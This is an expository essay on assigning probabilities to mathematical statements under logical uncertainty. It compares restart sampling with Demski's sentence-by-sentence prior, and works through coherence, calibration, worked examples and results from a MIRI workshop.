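# Assigning probabilities to unsettled logical questions: restarting a sampler or updating step by step

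## Logical uncertainty, coherence and calibration

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement whose truth follows from what one already accepts, but which one has not had the means to work out. The usual example is a remote digit of π, such as the one at position 10^100 in Yuan's *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). The definition of π fixes this digit, and a short program could print it, but nobody can run the program for long enough. A person who has to bet will put about 1/10 on each of the ten values. No random process produced the digit, and mathematicians have not proved that the ten digits appear equally often in π. Yet 1/10 still seems right, and someone who put 1/2 on the digit being 7 would seem to be making a mistake.

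Mathematicians often make estimates of this sort. By the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread among the integers, a large number N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime before anyone has tried dividing it, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Mathematicians also hold opinions about famous conjectures such as the Riemann hypothesis, with less arithmetic behind them. A known procedure would eventually produce the digit, but no known procedure is sure to settle a conjecture such as the claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and the usual axioms may not settle it at all.

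### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt

Probability theory has a standard test of whether a person's probabilities fit together, and a probability of 1/10 for a digit of π fails it. The test is coherence: the probabilities must obey the probability axioms and give 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. Yuan states the axioms for sentences as follows, with ⊤ for a sentence that is trivially true:

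- P(⊤) = 1.
- If two sentences are equivalent, they have the same probability.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Substituting ⊤ for φ in the last line gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, as expected. The middle line causes the problem, because once a person accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every sentence provable from them is equivalent to ⊤ and so has probability 1, however long the proof is and even if nobody has found it.

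Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, states the same test in terms of bets: probabilities are coherent if no series of bets at those odds would lose in every possible state of the world. Suppose the digit is 4. A person who assigns 1/10 to each value will pay 10 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the digit is 7, and will sell for 10 cents a ticket worth a dollar if it is 4. The ticket they bought pays nothing and the one they sold costs them a dollar, so they end up a dollar down. They would lose that dollar in every possible state of the world, because π is the same in all of them. Only a reasoner who is certain of every logical truth, which philosophers call being logically omniscient, avoids such losses.

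The problem can arise without large numbers. Someone drawing up the truth table of an unfamiliar formula grows more confident that the formula is a tautology as each row comes out true, even though coherence would have required certainty before the first row was filled in.

Coherence allows doubt about sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Yuan cites a theorem, which he believes is due to the logician Haim Gaifman: the coherent assignments that give a theory's axioms probability 1 are exactly those that come from a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. A person who accepts Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, can therefore be coherently unsure whether those axioms are consistent. They cannot be coherently unsure about the digit of π, because it has the same value in every model.

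### Savage's challenge and the replies to it

The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to found the theory of personal probability, raised a problem with it in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who must risk money on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) restate this as a problem about learning, asking how a person should represent uncertainty so that thinking or computing alone can change it.

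Seidenfeld and colleagues discuss one reply, from the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined an assistant, the "statistician's stooge", who knows which mathematical quantity is at stake but doesn't tell the statistician. The statistician then faces an ordinary unknown number and can coherently assign probability 1/10 to each digit. Using the stooge means giving up the principle of total evidence, which is that people should use everything they know.

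Ian Hacking, Garber and Gaifman loosen the rules about which sentences must have probabilities and how those probabilities must relate to one another. Hacking lets a person treat something as possible until they have worked out that it is not. Garber adds sentences of the form "h entails e" to the language and allows them probabilities below 1, much like ordinary factual claims. Gaifman requires coherence only over a limited set of sentences, those within reach of the person's deductive resources. Seidenfeld and colleagues keep the full standard of coherence and propose to measure how far a person falls short of it by the rate at which an opponent could impose a sure loss on them.

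Garber came to the question from empirical science. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation with an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If the evidence e already has probability 1, then conditioning on e leaves the theory's probability unchanged, so old evidence can never support a new theory. Garber argues that Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his theory entailed e, a discovery that a logically omniscient reasoner could not make. He also objects to judging logical ignorance more harshly than empirical ignorance. In his view, not knowing the least prime above one million (1,000,003) should be no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

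It is less clear how a reasoner should respond to such a discovery. The reasoner could update on the sentence "the theory entails e" in the ordinary way, but this changes nothing if the sentence already had probability 1. It could instead set the probability of e given the theory to 1 and adjust its other probabilities until they are coherent again. Garber finds this too permissive, because some of the allowed adjustments raise the probability of the theory and others lower it. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that neither Garber's own solution nor its successors can solve the problem of old evidence. That dispute is about scientific confirmation, and a person betting on the digit needs a price however it is resolved.

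A more basic doubt is whether a number between 0 and 1 correctly describes the failure. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a weak chess player who makes a move that allows checkmate in two. The player knew the rules and the position but failed to put that information together. He would learn nothing new if someone pointed out the line of play afterwards. Schwarz asks what impossible situation the player could have been giving credence to, such as one in which the bishop could not move, and finds no plausible answer.

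This is persuasive as an account of people, but it is less damaging if the aim is to design a reasoner, which is how Garber prefers to see the Bayesian enterprise. A machine that must accept or refuse a bet before its computation ends needs a price for the bet, and that price can be good or bad however we best describe the machine's internal state. Schwarz wants a theory to account for, among other things, the remark that the 12th digit of π is more likely to be above 3 than below it. Six of the ten digits are above 3 and three are below, so probabilities of 60% and 30% seem reasonable.

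### Theories, coin flips and conditioning

The methods for producing such prices share several parts. A theory is a set of sentences that one accepts as true together. For example, "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" form a small theory. Adding "n is odd" gives an inconsistent theory, because a contradiction follows from it.

The coin-flip prior gives every sentence probability 1/2, independently of all others. It represents a reasoner who has done no logic. Separate coin flips decide "the digit is 7" and "the digit is not 7", so both come up true with probability 1/4. The prior is therefore incoherent, and a reasoner who starts from it has to remove the contradictions afterwards.

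Conditioning sets the probability of everything the evidence rules out to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If a reasoner flips a fair coin to decide whether each of the ten sentences "the digit is 0" to "the digit is 9" is true, the coins can fall in 1,024 equally likely ways, and exactly one sentence comes out true in only ten of them. Conditioning on the fact that a digit has exactly one value leaves those ten, and the probability of "the digit is 7" drops from 1/2 to 1/10. This is the intuitive answer, but it depends on the choice of sentences. A reasoner who had flipped a coin only for "the digit is 7" would still assign it 1/2.

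The result of a calculation can also be evidence. David Corfield gives an example in a comment on Yuan's post. A student has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off and is 50% sure of it. A friend then mentions that with the height set to 0 the formula gives the correct area for a flat ring. If the formula is right, it must pass this test. Suppose the student had assigned probability 0.1 to the formula being wrong but passing anyway. The probability of passing was then 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and after conditioning on the pass the student should be 0.5/0.6, or about 83%, sure of the formula. A coherent reasoner could not have started with the 0.6, because whether the formula gives the right area for a ring can be proved or disproved, so its probability would already have been 1 or 0.

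### Bets and frequencies

On the betting interpretation, a probability of 1/10 for a mathematical sentence means a price of ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. There must be some way to settle the bet, and more computing power can provide one. For example, two people can bet on a digit of π just beyond those already computed, and settle when someone with a faster machine computes it. Their prices are then estimates, made with little computation, of what more computation will show. A bet on the digit at position 10^100 may never be settled in practice, and a bet on a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute can never be settled.

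Betting also suggests a weaker standard than coherence. Anyone with a larger computer can win money from a reasoner who cannot finish the calculation, so requiring immunity against every opponent is pointless. Under the standard Yuan describes, no one with an efficiently computable betting strategy should be able to win without bound unless they also risk losing without bound.

We can learn little from one settled question about whether the probability assigned to it was good. A given digit of π either is 7 or is not, so a probability of 1/10 will turn out either too low or too high. Probabilities can match a frequency only over a class of questions, and they are calibrated if they do. For example, about 90% of the statements to which a calibrated reasoner gives 90% are true. A reasoner who gives 1/10 to "this digit is 7" for each of the first thousand decimals of π is well calibrated on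 those statements, since 95 of the digits are sevens.

Calibration depends heavily on the class of sentences used to measure it. If a collection contains each sentence along with its negation, exactly half of the collection is true, so the coin-flip prior is perfectly calibrated on it without having learned anything. The same prior is badly wrong on the sentences "this digit is 7" alone. Narrowing the class can also change the calibrated probability. Near 10^100, about 1 in 230 numbers is prime, compared with 1 in 115 odd numbers and about 1 in 77 numbers divisible by neither 2 nor 3. Which figure a reasoner should use for a particular number seems to depend on how much trial division it has had time to do.

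A logically omniscient reasoner with true axioms gives probability 1 to the true sentences that its axioms settle and 0 to the false ones, so it is both coherent and calibrated on those sentences. A reasoner with limited time cannot be fully coherent, and it can be calibrated on one class of questions while doing poorly on another.

### Checking for contradictions in limited time

Even finding out whether a theory is consistent can be beyond such a reasoner. A program that writes out every proof from a given set of sentences, shortest first, will reach a contradiction after finitely many steps if there is one. If there is none, the program runs forever, and an observer can never tell from its output so far that no contradiction will appear later. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every finite set of sentences of first-order logic (the usual formal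 language of mathematics), whether the set is consistent. In a simpler language, whose sentences combine n basic claims using "and", "or" and "not", a truth table does settle the question, but it has 2^n rows, which is about 10^30 for a hundred basic claims.

In practice the reasoner has to use a consistency check that searches a set of sentences for a contradiction and stops after a fixed time. Suppose we add the sentence "8051 is prime" to ordinary arithmetic. A check that tries divisors up to 50 finds no contradiction, but one that continues to 83 does, because 8051 is 83 times 97. Passing the shorter check is still some evidence that the number is prime. About 1 in 9 numbers of this size are prime, but among those with no divisor between 2 and 50 the share is roughly 80%. A calibrated probability for the sentence would therefore start at about 11%, rise to about 80% as divisors up to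 50 are ruled out, and fall to 0 at 83. A calibrated reasoner thus learns by computation alone, as Savage's challenge requires, whereas a coherent reasoner would have assigned 0 throughout.

Four approaches try to produce probabilities of this kind. In restart sampling, the reasoner draws truth values for a whole set of sentences, and if it finds a contradiction, it discards them all and draws again. In sentence-by-sentence sampling, it builds a theory out of random sentences and discards only a new sentence that conflicts with those it has kept. The Demski prior is the distribution that results when shorter sentences are drawn more often. In sequential updating, the reasoner keeps a single probability distribution and revises it after each new proof or observation. The fourth approach is to learn from settled questions how often similar ones turn out to be true. Logical inductors do this,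 and their probabilities serve as market prices that no efficiently computable trader can exploit without limit.

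## The case for discarding an inconsistent draw and starting again

Restart sampling needs only a finite set S of sentences, a fair coin and a consistency check. To find the probability of a sentence in S, the reasoner follows these steps:

1. Flip the coin once for every sentence in S, counting heads as true and tails as false.
2. Discard the whole draw if it contradicts itself or the evidence.
3. Repeat until many draws have survived.
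4. Report the share of surviving draws in which the sentence is true.

Statisticians use the same technique, under the name rejection sampling, for distributions that they cannot draw from directly.

Suppose S contains two sentences, A and B, and the reasoner knows that A implies B. For example, A might be "n is divisible by 4" and B "n is even", where n is a number too laborious to compute. The two coins can fall in four equally likely ways. The reasoner discards the draw in which A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the three remaining draws and B in two, so P(A) = 1/3 and P(B) = 2/3. If the reasoner then learns that B is true, two draws remain and P(A) rises to 1/2.

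These probabilities respect the implication, but they aren't necessarily calibrated. One in four whole numbers is divisible by 4, and one in two is even. The coin flips don't reflect how common multiples of 4 are, and the check discards only contradictory draws.

### Why the surviving share is a conditional probability

Let q be the probability that a draw survives, and let a be the probability that it survives and also makes the sentence φ true. The first survivor appears on draw number k, with φ true in it, with probability (1 − q)^(k−1) · a, because the first k − 1 draws all have to fail. Adding this up over every possible k gives

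a · (1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …) = a/q.

This ratio is the probability that φ is true and the draw survives, divided by the probability that the draw survives. By definition, that is the conditional probability of φ given survival. In the example, q is 3/4 and a is 1/4, so the ratio is 1/3. Restart sampling therefore conditions the coin-flip prior on everything the check enforces, without the reasoner having to write the distribution down.

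A forum essay, *intelligence metrics with naturalized induction*, describes the procedure in the same terms while explaining a formula it credits to Benja Fallenstein. It adds that the sampler stops redrawing with probability 1, because every attempt has the same positive chance of success. The only exception is when the evidence rules out every draw, which makes the loop run forever.

The principle of maximum entropy gives the same probabilities without relying on sampling. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, another forum essay, sketches a method in which the reasoner proves what it can about a set of sentences and then adopts the maximum entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond what it has proved. If the proofs only rule out some combinations of truth values, that distribution gives equal probability to each remaining combination. Restart sampling with fair coins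 draws from this same distribution.

### Manfred's argument and the replies to it

In December 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, held a workshop on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The participants had found that the Demski prior responds badly to evidence about frequencies. In a later online discussion, a commenter called Manfred suggested a simple remedy. Anyone with computing power to spare could pick a model (a full assignment of truth values) at random as before, and throw it out if it conflicts with the evidence.

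Manfred also explained why discarding models should make the probabilities behave properly. A process that outputs random models describes a probability distribution over models, and learning a fact means conditioning that distribution on the fact. Discarding the models that violate the fact and drawing again has the same effect, because the remaining models keep their relative frequencies.

An example shows why the reasoner should discard the whole of an inconsistent draw. Suppose the reasoner knows that exactly one of three sentences a, b and c is true. Flipping a fair coin for each sentence gives eight equally likely draws. Only three are consistent with the evidence, so discarding the others gives each sentence probability 1/3. Now suppose the reasoner instead flips for one sentence at a time and keeps each result that is consistent with the earlier ones. If a comes up true, b and c must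 be false. If a comes up false, the reasoner flips for b, and c takes the opposite value. The probabilities of a, b and c are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the evidence gives no reason to favor a. The imbalance arises because the reasoner kept the flip for a without reconsidering it in light of the evidence.

One reply to Manfred was that the researchers wanted "conditioning to be conditioning". Manfred took this to mean that they would rather store a probability for each sentence and update it with the usual formula, P(A | B) = P(A and B)/P(B), than handle a distribution over models. Manfred liked the idea but pointed out that the reasoner would also have to store how the sentences depend on one another. The implication example shows why. Probabilities of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B are compatible with A implying B, and also with A excluding B. Learning B raises the probability of A to 1/2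 in the first case and lowers it to 0 in the second.

The reply also raised two objections that are more serious. First, the result is very sensitive to the choice of S and does not converge as S grows. Second, if S is finite, the reasoner has to restate evidence about a frequency so that it refers only to sentences in S.

### How the answer depends on the set of sentences

Suppose A and C are unrelated sentences and the reasoner has no evidence about either. If S contains only A, then P(A) = 1/2. If S also contains the sentence "A and C", but not C itself, the reasoner discards the draw in which "A and C" is true and A is false, because "A and C" implies A. A is true in two of the three remaining draws, so P(A) rises to 2/3 even though the reasoner has learned nothing about A.

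Adding more conjunctions of this kind raises P(A) further. If S contains A and the n conjunctions "A and C1" to "A and Cn", the conjunctions can take any of 2^n combinations of truth values when A is true, but must all be false when A is false. Hence P(A) = 2^n/(2^n + 1). Sentences of the form "A or D" lower P(A), because they must all be true when A is true but can each be true or false when A is false.

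| Sentences in S | Survivors with A true | Survivors with A false | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, "A and C" | 2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| A, "A and C1", "A and C2", "A and C3" | 8 | 1 | 8/9 |
| The same four, plus C1, C2 and C3 | 8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| A, "A or D1", "A or D2", "A or D3" | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |

Adding C1, C2 and C3 restores the balance because each can be true or false whether or not A is true.

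Jeremy Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a short note from the MIRI workshop, lists properties that a good prior should have. He imagines a mathematician with a finite memory who holds beliefs about a finite set S of sentences. As S grows to include the whole language, the mathematician's probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences join S. Restart sampling from coin flips fails this test. If S contains A and three conjunctions of the form A∧C, then P(A) is 8/9. Adding six disjunctions A∨D, with new sentences D1 to D6, leaves 8 consistent assignments with A true and 64 with A false, so P(A) drops to 1/9. Six new conjunctions then raise the first count to 512 and return P(A) to 8/9. This alternation can continue forever, even if the C's and D's eventually join S, as long as new compound sentences keep joining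 before their parts.

One repair is to require that S contain the parts of every sentence in it. This works for sentences built from basic claims with "and", "or" and "not". Each surviving draw is then one row of a truth table, and an unconstrained basic claim gets probability 1/2 however many compounds S contains. The requirement doesn't help with a sentence such as "every number has property Q", because no finite list of instances fixes its truth value. The reasoner also still has to choose which basic claims to begin with, and that choice determined whether the probability for the digit of π was 1/2 or 1/10.

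The choice of S also affects how the reasoner can use evidence about frequencies. Suppose it learns that exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10^100 have property Q, but S has room for sentences about only ten of those numbers. Any combination of truth values for the ten sentences is compatible with the 90% figure, so the evidence rules out no draws and each sentence keeps a probability of 1/2.

The reasoner could make the evidence affect the probabilities by restating it as "nine of the ten sentences in S are true". Ten of the 1,024 draws meet that condition, and each sentence is true in nine of them, so each gets a probability of 90%. But the reasoner knows only the original claim. The restated claim may be false, because the ten numbers in S may be unrepresentative, for example if they are in S because they have short names.

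### The cost of starting again

The chance that a draw survives shrinks quickly as S grows. Suppose S contains 100 pairs of sentences like A and B, with an implication inside each pair and no connection between pairs. Each pair passes the check with probability 3/4, and the draw survives only if all 100 pass, which has probability 0.75^100, or about 3 in 10^13. A machine that makes a billion draws a second would take about 52 minutes to produce one survivor. It would need about 2,500 survivors, and so three months, to reach a standard error of about one percentage point.

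Evidence increases the number of discarded draws. If the reasoner finds that twenty otherwise unconstrained sentences in S are true, only about one draw in a million agrees with all twenty. The reasoner can avoid these rejections by fixing those sentences as true instead of flipping a coin for each, but it cannot so easily foresee which combinations of the remaining sentences will be inconsistent.

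The probabilities in the example are easy to find, since they are still 1/3 and 2/3 for every pair. A reasoner who knows that the pairs are unrelated can restart each one separately. It then samples from the same distribution with an average of 4/3 attempts per pair, or about 133 in all. But mathematical sentences can seldom be separated this way, and deciding whether two of them are related can take as much work as deciding whether they are true. Counting the surviving combinations exactly does not solve the problem in general either, because a reasoner who could count them would also know whether there were any.

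*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* likewise describes repeated sampling from a process that generates a prior as simple and general but not very efficient. The method's definition is useful even where nobody could run it, because it specifies which distribution a faster algorithm ought to approximate. On small sets of sentences, the faster algorithm's results can be compared with that distribution.

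### What a time-limited check lets through

The examples so far assume a check that finds every contradiction. For this reason, *asymptotic logical uncertainty introduction*, a forum post that sorts approaches to the subject, describes work with a finite set of sentences as assuming logical omniscience on that set. A reasoner with limited time has to stop searching, so the surviving draws will include every consistent draw and also inconsistent ones whose contradictions take longer to find. The reasoner therefore reports the probability of φ given that the check found no contradiction, which can differ from its probability given that the draw is consistent.

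If S contains A, B and "A implies B", a full check keeps four of the eight possible draws, giving A and B probability 1/2 each and the implication 3/4. A check that only has time to compare sentences two at a time rejects any draw in which "A implies B" is false while A is false or B is true. But it keeps the inconsistent draw in which A and "A implies B" are true and B is false, because any two of those three values are consistent. Five draws then remain, and the probabilities become 3/5 for A, 2/5 for B and 4/5 for the implication. These probabilities are incoherent because A is true and B is false in two of the five draws, which means the implication should have probability 3/5.

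Pairwise checks also appear outside toy examples. MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduces a proposal by Paul Christiano. According to the proposal's abstract, the central difficulty is to relax logical consistency for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences or correct updating. In the simplified version in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities*, the reasoner enforces only conditions that it can check quickly between pairs of sentences, such as equal probabilities for a sentence and its double negation. Christiano's method solves for the probabilities directly instead of redrawing, but it still requires choosing how much logic to enforce.

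Fallenstein's formula, as *intelligence metrics with naturalized induction* presents it, discards any draw with a contradiction of length D or less. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to appear in such a contradiction, so D determines which sentences matter and the reasoner doesn't need a hand-picked S. A sentence with a short enough proof is true in every remaining draw and gets probability 1, and one with a short enough refutation gets 0. A sentence too long to appear in any contradiction within the limit stays at 1/2.

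It is unclear whether the probabilities of the sentences in between settle down as D increases. One commenter on the essay argued that they may not, because finding one new contradiction can move a sentence's probability from 1/2 to about 0.57. Another replied that a sentence that no axiom bears on should stay near 1/2, because every contradiction that favours it has a counterpart that favours its negation. The essay's author had no proof either way.

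A longer search also doesn't guarantee calibrated probabilities. After a search for divisors up to 50, a calibrated probability that 8051 is prime would be about 80%. If S contains only "8051 is prime", the sampler discards no draws and gives 1/2. Suppose S also contains nine sentences saying that 53, 59 and so on up to 89, the only primes left to try, divide 8051. The number is prime only if all nine are false, which happens in one of the 512 surviving draws. If the check also finds that no two of these primes can both divide 8051, ten draws survive and the probability is 1/10. All three answers are far from 80% because the sampler starts from fair coin flips, which are a poor way to guess whether a given prime divides a number. Until the search reaches 83, which divides 8051, the errors come from the prior and the choice of S.

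### Why coin flips learn nothing from examples

The coin-flip prior also prevents a reasoner from generalising. Suppose S contains twenty sentences, Q(1) to Q(20), each saying that a certain number has property Q, and the reasoner has proved the first ten. The coins for the other ten are independent of those results, so the probability of Q(11) is still 1/2, and it would stay there even after a million successes.

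The sampler does not extrapolate from patterns, and sometimes this is right. Someone who has found that 3, 5 and 7 are prime should not conclude that 9 is. But the sampler also fails to extrapolate when the pattern is real.

Adding the general law to S barely helps. Let G be the statement that every number has property Q, which implies each of the twenty instances. After ten successes, one possible draw survives with G true, and 1,024 survive with G false. The probability of G is then 1/1,025, and that of Q(11) is 513/1,025, or 50.05%. Once the reasoner has verified all twenty instances, the probability of G reaches 1/2, and further examples cannot raise it.

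Before any examples come in, G has a probability of about one in a million, since each instance it implies roughly halves its probability. This conflicts with another property on Hahn's list, which sets a minimum probability of 2^−ℓ for any sentence of length ℓ that logic does not rule out. A law with ℓ otherwise unrelated consequences in S has probability 1/(2^ℓ + 1), which is already below that minimum.

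None of this counts against restarting itself, because the argument that redrawing is conditioning does not assume fair or independent coins. It works for any distribution the reasoner can draw from. For example, the reasoner could start each draw by flipping an extra coin. On heads, one further coin decides all twenty sentences together, and on tails each sentence has its own coin as before. After ten successes, the probability of Q(11) is 1,025/1,026, about 99.9%. The sampler is also much faster, because about a quarter of draws agree with the ten examples, compared with one in 1,024 when the coins are separate.

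This prior includes only one pattern, and after a single failure among the examples it goes back to assigning 1/2 to every unobserved case. A more useful prior would give some weight to many patterns, such as "true for odd numbers" or "true except for multiples of 10", and more to the simpler ones. Manfred favoured such a prior, and Christiano's method starts from a function that gives shorter sentences more weight. *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* calls this kind of starting point essential for guarantees about learning from examples, but its author has reservations, because it is hard to say what information a reasoner has that makes longer sentences less likely to be true.

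## The case for building a theory one sentence at a time

A sampler can avoid both the choice of S and the waste of whole draws if it builds up a theory gradually. Abram Demski, in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012), proposes the following process:

1. Draw a random sentence from the whole language, with shorter sentences more likely to come up.
2. Discard the sentence if it contradicts the ones kept so far. Otherwise keep it.
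3. Repeat forever.

The probability of a sentence A is the chance that A ends up in the theory, and this distribution is the Demski prior. The sentences come from a simple random grammar, which picks each symbol with a fixed probability. Predicates, functions and variables are numbered, and the grammar generates each number digit by digit, with a 1/11 chance for each of the ten digits and for stopping. Each extra digit therefore makes a particular symbol eleven times less likely.

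The process never ends, but it settles any given sentence A after finitely many draws. The sampler eventually draws A and either keeps it or rejects it because the theory already implies "not A".

The results can differ from those of restart sampling. Suppose again that the reasoner knows that A implies B, and that the sampler draws only from A, "not A", B and "not B", each equally often. If A is drawn first, B must be true too. If "not B" is drawn first, A must be false. If B or "not A" is drawn first, the other claim is still open and is equally likely to turn out true or false. Hence P(A) = 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 and P(B) = 5/8, where restart sampling gave 1/3 and 2/3. The case in which only B is true is now less likely than either of the other two, because no single first draw settles both claims that way.

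Exactly one of a, b and c is true, and flipping coins for them in turn gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Drawing in random order also removes this imbalance, giving each 1/3, if the sampler draws the three sentences and their negations equally often. But if a and "not a" come up twice as often as the others, a gets 3/8 while b and c get 5/16 each. Instead of choosing S, the reasoner now has to choose how often to draw each sentence. In Demski's grammar, "not A" needs one more symbol than A and so comes up less often, which favours A for no good reason. A designer could prevent this by making a sentence and its negation equally likely to be drawn.

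A sampler that draws one claim or negation at a time rejects only the draw that causes a contradiction and keeps the rest of the theory. For the 100 unrelated pairs, it settles all 200 claims within about 1,200 draws on average, whereas restart sampling needed about three trillion draws to get one consistent result.

### Why the prior is coherent

Demski's first theorem states that his prior obeys four rules, which together amount to coherence:

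- A refutable sentence has probability 0, because the sampler always rejects it.
- A provable sentence has probability 1. It cannot conflict with a consistent theory, so the sampler keeps it when it comes up, as it eventually will.
- If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Once A is in the theory, anything that contradicts B also contradicts A. The sampler can therefore never rule out B, and B eventually joins.
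- P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). A theory that contains "A or B" cannot take in both "not A" and "not B", so it ends up with A or with B. It contains "A and B" exactly when it contains both. The rule then follows from the usual formula for the chance that at least one of two events happens.

Short consistent sentences also keep a reasonable probability. Any sentence that doesn't contradict itself stays if it is drawn first, so its probability is at least the chance of drawing it. Restart sampling gave no such guarantee, since a general law lost probability with every instance that joined S. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a descendant of the prior with a similar safeguard. While a sentence remains unsettled, it might be the next one drawn, so nobody can push its probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 by choosing which proofs to show the reasoner first.

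### Learning from examples

This minimum probability lets the reasoner generalise, which it could not do with independent coin flips. Take again the law G, that every number has property Q, and suppose the axioms leave the individual cases open. If the chance of drawing G is 1/1,000, then the probability that Q(1) to Q(n) are all true is at least 1/1,000 for every n. That probability is the product of the probabilities of each instance given the instances before it. At most nine of these factors can be 1/2 or less, because ten would bring the product down to 1/1,024 or less. A reasoner who conditions on a long run of successes must therefore come to expect the next success with near certainty. *The Two-Update Problem* points out that adding the instances to the axioms, rather than conditioning on them, may give different probabilities.

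The probability of the law G need not approach 1. A single consistent sentence can state that Q holds for 0 and for everything reached from 0 by adding 1, but fails for some further object that the axioms do not exclude. This sentence implies every instance of G but also that G is false. The sampler may draw it, and no number of successful instances will rule it out. Demski accepts this as a consequence of first-order logic, though he regards it as undesirable in some settings. The prior has more trouble with known frequencies such as 90%, where Hahn reports that it fails.

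In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues construct a distribution that can become certain of a general law, but Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues note in *Logical Induction* (2016) that it has no computable approximation. Will Sawin and Demski found another problem, in a result published by MIRI. If a reasoner's computable probabilities converge to 1 on every true law of the form "every number passes this test", then under some plausible further conditions the reasoner will disbelieve some true sentences of the form "for every number there is another that passes this test with it". The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 has this second form.

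### The algorithm, line by line

No program can compute the prior exactly, because no check can always confirm that a theory is consistent. Demski's algorithm estimates P(A) with a consistency check that runs for a limited time t. It keeps two counts, y for samples with A and n for samples with "not A". t, y and n all start at 1.

1. Clear the theory.
2. Draw a random sentence and add it to the end of the theory.
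3. Spend time t looking for a contradiction in the theory. If the search finds one, remove the newest sentence.
4. Return to step 2 unless the theory now contains A or "not A".
5. Add 1 to y if the theory contains A, or 1 to n if it contains "not A".
6. Add 1 to t and return to step 1.

The estimate is y/(y + n), which equals 1/2 before the first sample. Steps 2 to 4 form an inner loop that builds one theory, and the other steps form an outer loop that counts theories. Demski's comments are a better guide to implementing the algorithm here than the printed code, which tests the last sentence drawn instead of the theory and so would count A even if the check had just rejected A.

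Suppose the theory contains A and "A implies B", and the sampler draws "not B". A restart sampler would discard everything, but the inner loop removes only "not B". The algorithm starts again from an empty theory only after it has recorded an answer, so that the sentences in one sample do not influence the next.

Demski's second theorem is that the estimate converges to P(A). Any inconsistent theory has a contradiction that a long enough search will find. As t rises, the chance that a sample contains an undetected contradiction falls towards zero, while the chance of a consistent sample does not. Consistent samples eventually make up nearly all of the count, and they contain A with the right probability. The algorithm never deletes its early faulty samples, but their effect on the estimate shrinks. If the first thousand samples were all faulty, they could shift an estimate based on a million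 samples by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

The theorem gives no deadline, because a contradiction may take arbitrarily long to find.

Demski sees some advantage in this delay. If a law follows from the evidence but the proof is too long to find in time t, the algorithm treats the law like any other unproved sentence. The law's estimated probability will then tend to rise as the reasoner verifies more instances. He adds that making this claim precise would require further assumptions about the approximation, so the theorem by itself doesn't show that the intermediate estimates are good.

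### Dead ends

A time-limited check can also leave the sampler unable to continue. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* reports that participants ran into this problem with a construction by Fallenstein and Christiano that closely resembles Demski's. It goes through all sentences in turn. If the theory so far proves or refutes a sentence, the theory stays the same. Otherwise, the construction randomly adds either the sentence or its negation.

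The participants wanted a distribution that also covered theories nobody yet knew to be inconsistent, so they replaced the full check with a search for short contradictions. But such a search can reject both A and "not A" while finding nothing wrong with the theory they would join. For example, suppose the check examines only three sentences at a time, and the theory contains these four:

- A implies B.
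- A implies not B.
- Not A implies B.
- Not A implies not B.

Any three of the four sentences are consistent, since each rules out just one of the four combinations of truth values for A and B. All four together are inconsistent, but the check cannot detect this. The check finds a contradiction with the first two sentences if the reasoner now tries to add A, and with the last two if it tries to add "not A".

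Demski's inner loop can get stuck in the same way. It removes only the newest sentence, and t doesn't increase until the loop ends. If the check keeps rejecting both A and "not A", the loop runs forever. His proof of the second theorem doesn't address this possibility.

The workshop participants considered going back and adjusting earlier probabilities. They abandoned the idea because they could not guarantee that each sentence's probability would settle instead of oscillating.

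A commenter in the discussion of Fallenstein's formula suggested a rule for repairing contradictions that was meant to avoid such oscillation. The reasoner numbers the sentences from shortest to longest, leaving out negations, and flips a coin to set the truth value of each in turn. After each flip, it searches for contradictions using proofs no longer than the newest sentence. When it finds one, it reverses the truth value of the highest-numbered sentence involved and searches again.

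The numbering produces a limit. Once the first m sentences have consistent truth values, any later contradiction must involve a sentence numbered above m, and the rule reverses that sentence's value and leaves the first m alone. Every sentence therefore settles on one value, and the final theory is consistent because the search would eventually have found any contradiction. The numbering also affects the probabilities. If exactly one of a, b and c is true and they are numbered 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities are again 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

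As stated, however, the rule can still get stuck. If short proofs refute both values of a sentence, the search will keep reversing that sentence. The two refutations together show that the lower-numbered sentences they use are inconsistent, so the reasoner could instead reverse the highest-numbered of those.

*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) prevents dead ends with a stricter check. The check rejects a theory if a short enough proof leads to a contradiction, or if there is a short enough sentence that could be added to the theory neither as true nor as false. In the example above, the first three implications can join the theory, but the check rejects the fourth because it would leave no acceptable value for A. This takes a lot of computation because the check has to try possible additions to the theory, and then additions to those.

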